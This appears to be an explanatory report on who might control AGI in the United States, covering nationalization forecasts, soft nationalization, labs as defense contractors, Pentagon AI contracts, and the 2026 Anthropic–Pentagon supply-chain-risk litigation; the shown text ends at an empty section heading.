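# How governments and AI labs might share control of AGI: the rival forecasts to nationalization

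## What outcomes compete with nationalization?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work. Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models and are the closest to building AGI. Some forecasters expect the United States government to nationalize these labs, taking ownership and full control of them, by about the time AGI arrives. Others expect ownership and control to settle into a different arrangement. The labs might become defense contractors, join the government in a single project, or sell it shares. They might also stay private under ordinary regulation, or grow strong enough to steer the state or rival it.

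The first thing a government would want to control is the model, a computer program that turns inputs such as text or images into outputs. Developers train a model on data rather than writing out its behavior by hand. As Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that represent the strength of the connections inside it. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but the finished weights are just a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips. A lab that keeps the file private can sell access to the model and cut a customer off, but once a lab publishes the file, as the makers of "open-weight" models do, it cannot take back the copies.

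The best-known forecast of a government takeover is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to neglect AGI for too long, as they had neglected Covid in early 2020, and then act suddenly, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of AI hacking or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs. The leading labs would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner argued mainly that only a government could protect the model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would at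 first be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argued that competing startups would find it hard to slow down for safety.

Aschenbrenner did not insist on literal nationalization. He wrote that the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, or that the labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. In a footnote, he concedes that this would be an unusually private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. His forecast is about who commands the work rather than who owns the company, although people usually discuss it as "nationalization". If the labs are still privately owned in 2028, that will not by itself show that the forecast failed.

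### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Ownership and control are often separate. The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private-sector partner operates it. A government can also hold non-voting shares in a company. S. Yash Kalash (2026), of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, recommends this in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* because it would give the public a share of the income but no power over what the models do. A golden share lets a government veto certain major decisions however little of the company it owns. Even without owning any of a company, the US government can direct some of its work. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a company put its government contracts ahead of its other work.

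The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) treats "nationalization" as a word that can hide as much as it clarifies. It focuses instead on who has custody of a frontier system, who can release it and who makes the final decisions about it. Control of a model consists of at least five such decision rights, which different parties can hold.

The earliest form of control in a model's life is the right to start or stop training. A government can hold this right without taking part in the daily work. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) regard official authority over when a training run begins and ends as sufficient, even if a company's engineers choose the data and the settings. Their paper, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, reports on a forecasting workshop they ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

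Unlike a factory, a model's weights can be copied, so a government and a lab can each keep a copy and run it without asking the other. Whoever holds the weights must also guard them against theft, and Aschenbrenner thought a private company would probably fail at this without the intelligence agencies' help.

Approving release means deciding whether anyone outside the lab can use the model. Whoever sets the terms of use decides what those users may do with it. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this right in early 2026, when the company refused to drop two limits on military use. The last right is to take the profit, which matters more to voters and investors than to generals and can be transferred without the other four.

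Anderson-Samways and Delaney needed a test precise enough to forecast with, so they counted a project as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop development and acquires the finished model to deploy as it sees fit. Participants in their workshop gave an average 34 percent chance that the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would meet this test if it arrives in the United States by 2035. Two of their hypothetical cases fail the test even though they give the government substantial power. In one, the White House gets a daily report on a lab's training run and can order a halt, but never does, and the company deploys the model itself. In the other, the government stays out of training, but the law obliges the company to hand over a copy of any model with certain military abilities. Each case gives the government only half of what the test requires.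 A combination of the two could pass, even with the company still in private hands.

### Soft nationalization

The most direct reply to Aschenbrenner came the same year, in Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They argued that a single government-led project was unlikely. They expected the US government to gain control gradually, through rules, contracts and access, without taking full ownership of the labs, a process they called soft nationalization. Their essay lists thirteen sets of policy levers, most of them ranging from mild to severe. For management, the government might begin by placing advisers in a lab's leadership, move on to a joint management committee or board seats, and end by choosing the executives. For computing power, it might start with a reporting requirement for large clusters of chips and end by owning them. Officials would use whatever combination of levers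 addressed the current security concern, with total nationalization as a last resort.

Cheng and Katzke thought so partly because American policymakers credit private competition with the country's lead in AI and would fear losing it. They also pointed to the size of the companies. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and their AI work was hard to separate from the rest of the business. Above all, they expected milder measures to give the government what it wanted at a lower price. No company of OpenAI's size changes ownership in any of their three scenarios. In the most drastic one, the government buys a single biotech startup in 2035, after the startup's model has made terrible bioweapons easy to design.

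The argument from size is weaker than it looks because it applies much less to taking one model than to buying Google. Anderson-Samways and Delaney point out that a nationalization could transfer only the project team and its resources, or only the weights of a half-trained system. Cheng and Katzke themselves acknowledged that taking just the labs would be more plausible than taking their parent companies.

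Whether the milder levers would be enough depends on how frightened officials become. One reader of *Soft Nationalization* objected that its obstacles belong to a world in which AI is a normal technology. The reader argued that a government very worried about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) would get around the legal and economic difficulties, and that the result would be full nationalization or something hard to tell from it. A co-author replied that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that Washington probably wants control only over cyber operations, weapons development and China's access, which it could have with little or no ownership. The co-author expected officials to need several years to become as alarmed as AI researchers are, and to try many of the milder levers in the meantime.

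So far, the gradual account fits events better. In mid-2026, a contributor to The Cairo Review judged the United States "not close to formal nationalization" and described the current arrangement as "state access without formal state control." Labs voluntarily let the government examine new models before release, but the government neither owns nor runs the labs. This is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because the dates he gave have not yet arrived. The same arrangement would also be likely early on under either forecast, since the contributor thinks outright seizure becomes a serious option only after milder measures have failed or a crisis has struck.

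The word "nationalization" is now used loosely. Kalash argues that nationalization begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls and security vetoes, and that it has therefore already begun. A forecast of nationalization can hardly be wrong under a definition that broad. Even Cheng and Katzke's own term is too broad, because it covers mild measures such as government contracts and some forms of oversight. A reader pointed out that these are common in many industries, and one of the two authors agreed that the label suits them badly.

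### The end states compared

The table shows who would hold each decision right under six end states, each in its simplest form. A defense contractor here is one lab that agrees to build a model for the government. In a joint project, two or more labs, public or private, work together under government coordination. State shareholding means the government owns a minority stake. Under arm's-length regulation, labs stay private and make their own decisions, subject to government rules, tests and penalties.

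Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations worries about lab dominance. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), he observes that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do. The labs also have far more money behind them. The U.S. government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

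| End state | Start or stop training | Hold the weights | Approve release | Set terms of use | Take the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| Defense contractor | Government for the contracted model; lab for its other models | Government, often with a second copy at the lab | Government for the contracted model; lab for its other models | Government and lab, by contract | Lab |
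| Joint project | Government, with the partners' advice | The project, under government security | Government | Government, within the partners' agreement | Partners, by agreement |
| State shareholding | Lab, unless the state's shares carry a veto | Lab | Lab, unless the state's shares carry a veto | Lab | All shareholders, the government included |
| Arm's-length regulation | Lab, within public rules | Lab, under security rules | Lab, after any required tests | Lab, within the law | Lab, after tax |
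| Lab dominance | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab, even for government customers | Lab |

Profiting from an AI model is largely separate from controlling it. A contractor can earn well from a model that it isn't allowed to train, release or switch off on its own authority. A government that owns 5 percent of a lab's shares collects dividends but may have no say in those decisions. Share ownership alone is therefore a misleading guide to control in both cases.

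The table also assumes that somebody builds AGI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, consider a US national project and a "light-touch" world of private labs, but also an international halt to frontier AI and a standoff in which countries hold back each other's progress by threatening sabotage. They expect governments to step in as AI comes to matter for military and economic power, and had seen no credible account of how the light-touch world could last. If they are right, the arrangement in the table's arm's-length row would eventually give way to one of the others.

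Real cases can fall into several rows at once, and by mid-2026 OpenAI fell into three. It was doing a growing amount of government work, it was submitting models for voluntary evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and it had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake.

Governments can also exert some control without any written agreement. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading lab and unofficially ask to follow its progress. Any lab that knew how many export and security laws the government could invoke would probably agree. Something similar may already be happening. According to reporting cited by The Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe the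 government expects early access to their advanced models, whether or not any rule requires it.

Cloud companies can also have some influence over a model's release without holding any of the five rights. Frontier labs rent much of their computing power from a handful of these companies. According to press accounts, Amazon's cloud division alerted officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The government then temporarily restricted access to the model.

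The Cairo Review's contributor thinks the most likely outcome for the United States is a mixture in which the labs stay privately owned but accept security clearances, classified work, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. This combines elements of the regulation and contractor rows, and its closest existing model is the American defense industry.

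## Could AI labs become defense contractors?

The American defense industry combines private ownership with heavy government control. Lockheed Martin belongs to its shareholders, but the Pentagon decides which of its fighter jets to fund and how many to buy, and the company needs the government's permission to sell them abroad. Lockheed is a prime contractor, meaning it contracts directly with the government for a major system and manages the subcontractors. The government has several ways to control such a company, and some work much better for missiles than for an AI model anyone can subscribe to.

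### How the government controls a prime contractor

Governments have leverage over defense contractors mainly because the contractors lack other customers. Only governments buy fighter jets. If the Pentagon cancels a jet program, the production line may close, so a contractor accepts demands it would refuse from an ordinary customer. A frontier lab sells much the same model to consumers, companies and agencies. If one agency leaves, the lab can use the spare computing power to serve other customers.

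A product with a single buyer also has no market price, so on many large weapons projects the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. The contractor must follow the Cost Accounting Standards when assigning costs to each contract, and government auditors check its books. Officials learn in detail how the company spends its money and can refuse to pay for waste. Commercial products are generally exempt from these rules because officials trust competition to keep prices fair, and an AI subscription easily qualifies as one.

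The Pentagon's first deals with the labs were looser still, because they used "other transaction agreements", which fall outside most procurement rules. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's 2025 agreement as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards. Audits would matter more if the government paid for a training run of its own. The lab would use much of the same research for its public models, so somebody would have to decide how much of the research cost to charge to the taxpayer.

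Security clearances carry over better. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and each employee who handles secrets needs a personal one. The government can refuse or withdraw either, which gives it power over any lab that wants classified work. But that power covers only part of the staff, because clearances normally go to US citizens and frontier labs recruit from all over the world. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, expects clearance requirements to split a lab's workforce and make it harder for colleagues to talk.

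The government can classify an entire weapons program, including the weapon, but when an AI model is also sold to the public, it can hide only what it does with its own version. That secrecy can keep the lab from knowing how its own product is used. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

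Export controls could give the government more influence over labs than its own purchases would. A weapons maker needs a license to sell abroad, and often even to share technical data with a foreign employee. Officials could treat model weights the same way. Restricting foreign customers' access over the internet would be harder to enforce, but the threat would be effective because the lab would lose revenue immediately. Growth in a lab's foreign business would weaken the government's influence as a dominant buyer but strengthen its influence through export controls.

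The last lever is ownership of the product. Under the Pentagon's standard rules, the government gets nearly unrestricted rights in software whose development it fully funded, much narrower rights in software that a company funded itself, and usually just the ordinary license for commercial software. The labs paid to train their own models, so by default the government is a licensee. To hold the weights of a frontier model, it would have to pay for the training or negotiate for a copy. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the two sides are free to negotiate these rights.

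### What the Pentagon has bought since 2025

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025) with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

A ceiling is the most the government may pay, and the sums it has publicly committed are far smaller. It committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing (Breaking Defense, *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025), and HigherGov still listed a total of $2.0 million at the end of March 2026. US Cyber Command signed a separate agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, listed by HigherGov at $3.5 million. Public databases may miss classified spending. Wide government use can also bring in little money. GSA (2025), the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1.

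The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The four labs had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models performed and forecast the risks of future ones. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and threats. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The arrangement also gives the labs some influence over the Pentagon, which is supposed to direct them.

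Anthropic was the first of the four to work on classified networks, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. In early 2026 it refused to drop its limits on military use. The Pentagon barred it as a "supply chain risk", and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Before the ruling, on May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its secret and top-secret networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) noted that some of the eight might still have been waiting for authorization.

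The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a portal for sensitive but unclassified work, built for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He expected to move the rest by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

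| Lab | 2025 ceiling | Classified networks | Terms of use for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | Agreement in February 2026 | "All lawful purposes", with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Google | $200 million | Agreement by May 2026 | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose" |
| SpaceX's AI division | $200 million | Agreement by May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" |
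| Anthropic | $200 million | First to gain access; about 90 percent replaced by September 2026 | No new agreement, after the company insisted on its two limits |

Reuters (2026) took the wording for Google from a report in The Information, a technology news site. Less is public about the intelligence agencies. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are accurate, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was relying on a company that the department had barred.

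OpenAI has published the most about its terms. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes a service that runs only in the cloud. OpenAI operates its own safety filters, keeps staff with security clearances involved and can end the contract if the government breaks it. The NSA would need a separate agreement. This transfers only modest power to the government compared with the full contractor arrangement, in which the government directs the training of its model and holds the weights. OpenAI still trains and releases its models as it likes, and the two sides share only the right to set terms of use.

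It is debatable how much of that right OpenAI kept. The contract forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so it could loosen the limit. OpenAI says the contract holds the government to today's rules. The language it published cites one weapons directive by its date, January 2023, but the broader phrase about law, regulation and policy is undated. Outsiders cannot resolve this from the released documents, because the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight".

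The Pentagon specifies how the missiles it buys should perform, and it has tried to do the same with an AI model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used a contract document to request a version with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause and gave way when the company objected. A contractor with no other customers would have found it harder to refuse.

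### How much would the government have to buy?

In June 2025, OpenAI won a $200 million Pentagon contract, which Breaking Defense said equaled 2 percent of the company's annual revenue, then $10 billion. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The full $200 million would be about 0.4 percent of that, even if the Pentagon paid it in a single year.

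Lockheed is at the other extreme, since the US government buys most of what it sells. If OpenAI's other customers kept spending about $50 billion a year, the government would have to match that to supply half of OpenAI's revenue, spending 250 times the ceiling for the whole contract every year. To supply three-quarters, it would have to spend $150 billion a year.

Current federal spending on AI is far below this. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The government had committed $7.2 billion under them, or about $2.8 billion a year, spread over many companies. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, nearly all of it in defense. Even if OpenAI received all of that money, it would equal less than two years of the company's current revenue.

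A frightened government could still find $50 billion, which is about a twentieth of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion. But spending that much would make the government the dominant customer of only one lab, and only until that lab's other sales grew again.

SpaceX is the closest to a traditional contractor. US government agencies supplied a fifth of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That is about $3.7 billion, but the total covers rockets and satellites as well as AI. The AI division took in $3.2 billion from all customers, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), so the full $200 million would be about 6 percent of its annual sales. Washington has more leverage over SpaceX than over OpenAI, but it also relies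 on SpaceX to launch its astronauts and military satellites, which limits how hard it can push.

The government can control one of a company's products without supplying enough revenue to make the company dependent on it. The Pentagon has a great deal of say over the warplanes it buys from Boeing, but little over the airliners Boeing sells to airlines. Similarly, the government could pay a lab to train one model for its exclusive use. But military and commercial products would be harder to keep separate in AI. Boeing's fighters and airliners are different machines, whereas a lab's best military model would probably share most of its design, and perhaps its weights, with the model it sells to the public.

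### Can commercial revenue keep the labs independent?

The Cairo Review's contributor expects the labs to come to resemble the defense industry even though they have other customers, mainly because they need more than sales from the government, including chips, electric power, building permits and access to foreign markets. If frontier models also became central to work such as cyber operations, targeting support or logistics, the contributor expects the government to demand guaranteed access and the right to overrule the lab. Classified development work, secure facilities and priority access to computing power in a crisis would give officials much of what they want while avoiding most of the difficult questions a takeover would raise about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution.

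This is a good argument that labs will take on a defense contractor's obligations, but a weaker one that the government will decide what they build. The government decides what Lockheed builds because it is Lockheed's main customer. A lab could employ staff with security clearances, report to several agencies and give the military priority in a war, while still designing every model for the commercial market.

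jhallard argues that commercial business is also what keeps a lab at the frontier. Users supply the feedback that improves the next model, and their payments persuade investors to fund more chips. Better coding models then speed up the lab's own research. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. Work slows, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors start to worry about political risk, so the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

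The scenario is invented and begins with a lab that resists. A willing contractor might lose fewer people. There is some evidence that customers react to military work. ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after OpenAI announced its classified deal, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. But the fear of losing customers has not kept labs out of defense. OpenAI kept the deal, and its revenue was far higher at the end of 2026 than when it took its first Pentagon contract.

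The claim that government conditions slow work down has better support. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Because the commercial market gets the newest tools first, a government that wants them has a reason not to interfere with that market.

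Commercial revenue lets a lab turn down a contract, but it does not let the lab dictate terms to the Pentagon. After Anthropic refused, OpenAI, Google and xAI soon signed. Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake, and he wants several suppliers, partly because the leading lab changes so often. As long as three or four labs are close in quality, the Pentagon and any one lab can do without each other. If one lab pulled far ahead, the Pentagon would need that lab's model and would have much more reason to control it.

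### Palantir and Anduril as nearer models

Two younger defense companies resemble the labs more than Lockheed does. Palantir, founded in 2003 with early money from the CIA's venture fund, develops data software without waiting for an agency to commission it, then licenses it to governments and businesses. In 2016 Palantir won a lawsuit against the Army, which had set out to develop its own intelligence system without properly considering commercial products. Anduril, founded in 2017, builds drones, sensors and weapons largely with investors' money and then offers them for sale. Both companies keep more control over their designs than a contractor that works to a government specification and bills for its costs.

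Palantir is a better match for a lab than Anduril, because Anduril sells mainly to the military and so depends on one kind of customer, as the old primes do. Palantir is also known for placing its engineers with customers to fit the software to their work. OpenAI's February 2026 contract similarly allows its engineers to work inside military commands.

But Palantir is also an intermediary between the labs and the military. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as newcomers to government contracting that had won some awards directly and also sold through established suppliers. Claude reached the classified networks through such suppliers. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, later switched from Claude to other models, and its users now have ChatGPT and Grok.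 Michael said that this part of the move was complete months before September. Palantir kept its role when the lab supplying the model changed, which makes the lab look more like a replaceable subcontractor than a prime contractor.

A lab could improve its position by selling the military a complete system of its own. OpenAI told DefenseScoop in 2025 that its prototype project might lead to a follow-on production agreement covering any of its services. A large agreement would make OpenAI harder to replace and give the Pentagon a stronger reason to ask for a say in how OpenAI trains its models.

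## What did the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute decide?

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is the main test so far of whether a lab can limit military use of its model. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that came to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autonomous warfare, a model could pick out a target, decide that the conditions for an attack existed and launch the weapon by itself, as Judge Gregory Katsas explained in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), one of two court rulings on the dispute.

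### From contract terms to a blacklist

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the California half of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a petition the company filed later, reports that Anthropic considered Claude unsafe for autonomous warfare and the law on mass surveillance outdated. Better models might remove the safety objection but would not remove the surveillance one, because "all lawful uses" would include any surveillance that an outdated law allows.

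The Pentagon already had access to Anthropic's model. In emails that a court released, Amodei and Emil Michael argued about guardrails (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, so keeping Anthropic's limits would have required an exception to a general rule.

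On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a security risk and essential to national security. Hegseth chose the label, so neither court had to decide whether the Act can force a company to give up its contract terms.

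Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors, suppliers and partners to stop all commercial activity with the company. He made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). As of September, no other American company had received the designation.

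The Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out. But ending its own contract would not have stopped other contractors from building Claude into the systems they sell to the military.

Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's wording or something close to it. Even the limits in OpenAI's contract depend on current law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold if the government changed its rules.

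### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Parloff, who covered the California hearing for the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the Washington case challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The California case concerned the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, an older defense procurement law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

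Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair process. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, she wrote (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. But she called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, so the ruling gave Anthropic no right to a contract.

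Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design to disrupt its use. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic's restrictions could fit this definition. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to withhold functions the Pentagon believed it had contracted for (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

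Katsas had some evidence for this. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way overseas. An officer who plans to use a model in an operation needs to know beforehand whether it will refuse.

Anthropic replied that once Claude is running on classified systems, the company "has no ability to access, alter, or shut it down." According to Anthropic, the Pentagon then changed its argument and said its real concern was changes made before each new version arrives. Both points can be true, because a copy of the weights gives the military lasting control of one version, but the lab still decides what to train into the next. The copy also includes the model's refusals, since they are part of the weights.

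Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority and its critics disagree mainly about how hostile a supplier must be to count as a risk. The D.C. majority held that a supplier can be a risk under § 4713 without any bad motive. Yang explained in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the statute in the California case covers only adversaries who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate government systems.

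The words "any person" support the majority, but the rest of the sentence favors Anthropic. "Otherwise manipulate" follows a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of such a list in light of the items before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

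The two courts also gave different accounts of why Hegseth acted. Lin found direct evidence that Anthropic's speech had motivated him. He had publicly attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism." Katsas concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
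|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary | Any person, even without bad motives |
| The Pentagon's reason for acting | Retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Fair process | No, because notice came too late | Yes, because prompt notice and a chance to respond followed |
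| Outcome | Judge struck down the designation and the wider bans | Court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

### What the Pentagon and its contractors can do now

Both rulings can be in force because they cover different actions. Lin's order bars the government from enforcing Trump's ban, so civilian agencies can use Claude. It also blocks enforcement of Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

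A contractor could therefore use Claude on work for a bank but not on work for the Army. Keeping the two kinds of work separate may not be worth the effort. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many stop, the narrow ban that survived will have some of the effect of the broad one that Lin struck down.

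Neither ruling is necessarily final. In April, the government appealed Lin's earlier, temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California. That court paused the case until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and the appeal was still open in October. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

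In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts also gives the judges a reason to rehear the case.

Congress could settle the matter first. At the end of July, a defense bill for the next year included language that would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the California hearing. If that language became law, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a lab that set limits, but keeping the lab out of other companies' defense work would be much harder.

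### Can the state discipline a lab it does not own?

The government showed that it can hurt a lab without owning any of it. It pushed Claude out of most classified work within about six months, and Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The D.C. ruling also makes the threat of designation more useful against other labs. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests and can change the next version. OpenAI runs its own safety filters on the service it sells the Pentagon, which arguably gives it more opportunity to interfere during an operation than Anthropic had. Under Katsas's reasoning, a defense secretary who fell out with OpenAI could probably designate it too.

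CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. CCIA had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

But the punishment did not change Anthropic's terms. In October, the company was still in court defending its refusal. The Pentagon also gained no say over how Anthropic trains Claude, who holds the weights or when the company releases a new version. It gave up a model its staff were using and bought others. Exclusion is a poor way to gain control of a lab, because a government loses its influence as a customer when it stops buying.

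It is hard to tell whether the example frightened the other labs into agreement. OpenAI signed within days of Anthropic's refusal, before anyone knew how damaging the designation would be, and Hegseth had been demanding the same language since January. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, one of fifteen on its side, compared with one for the government.

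The government was also divided. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company had done what the administration asked. A day later, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A lab that is out of favor with one department can seek support from another, which would be much harder if the state owned it.

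### Do courts protect a lab's right to refuse?

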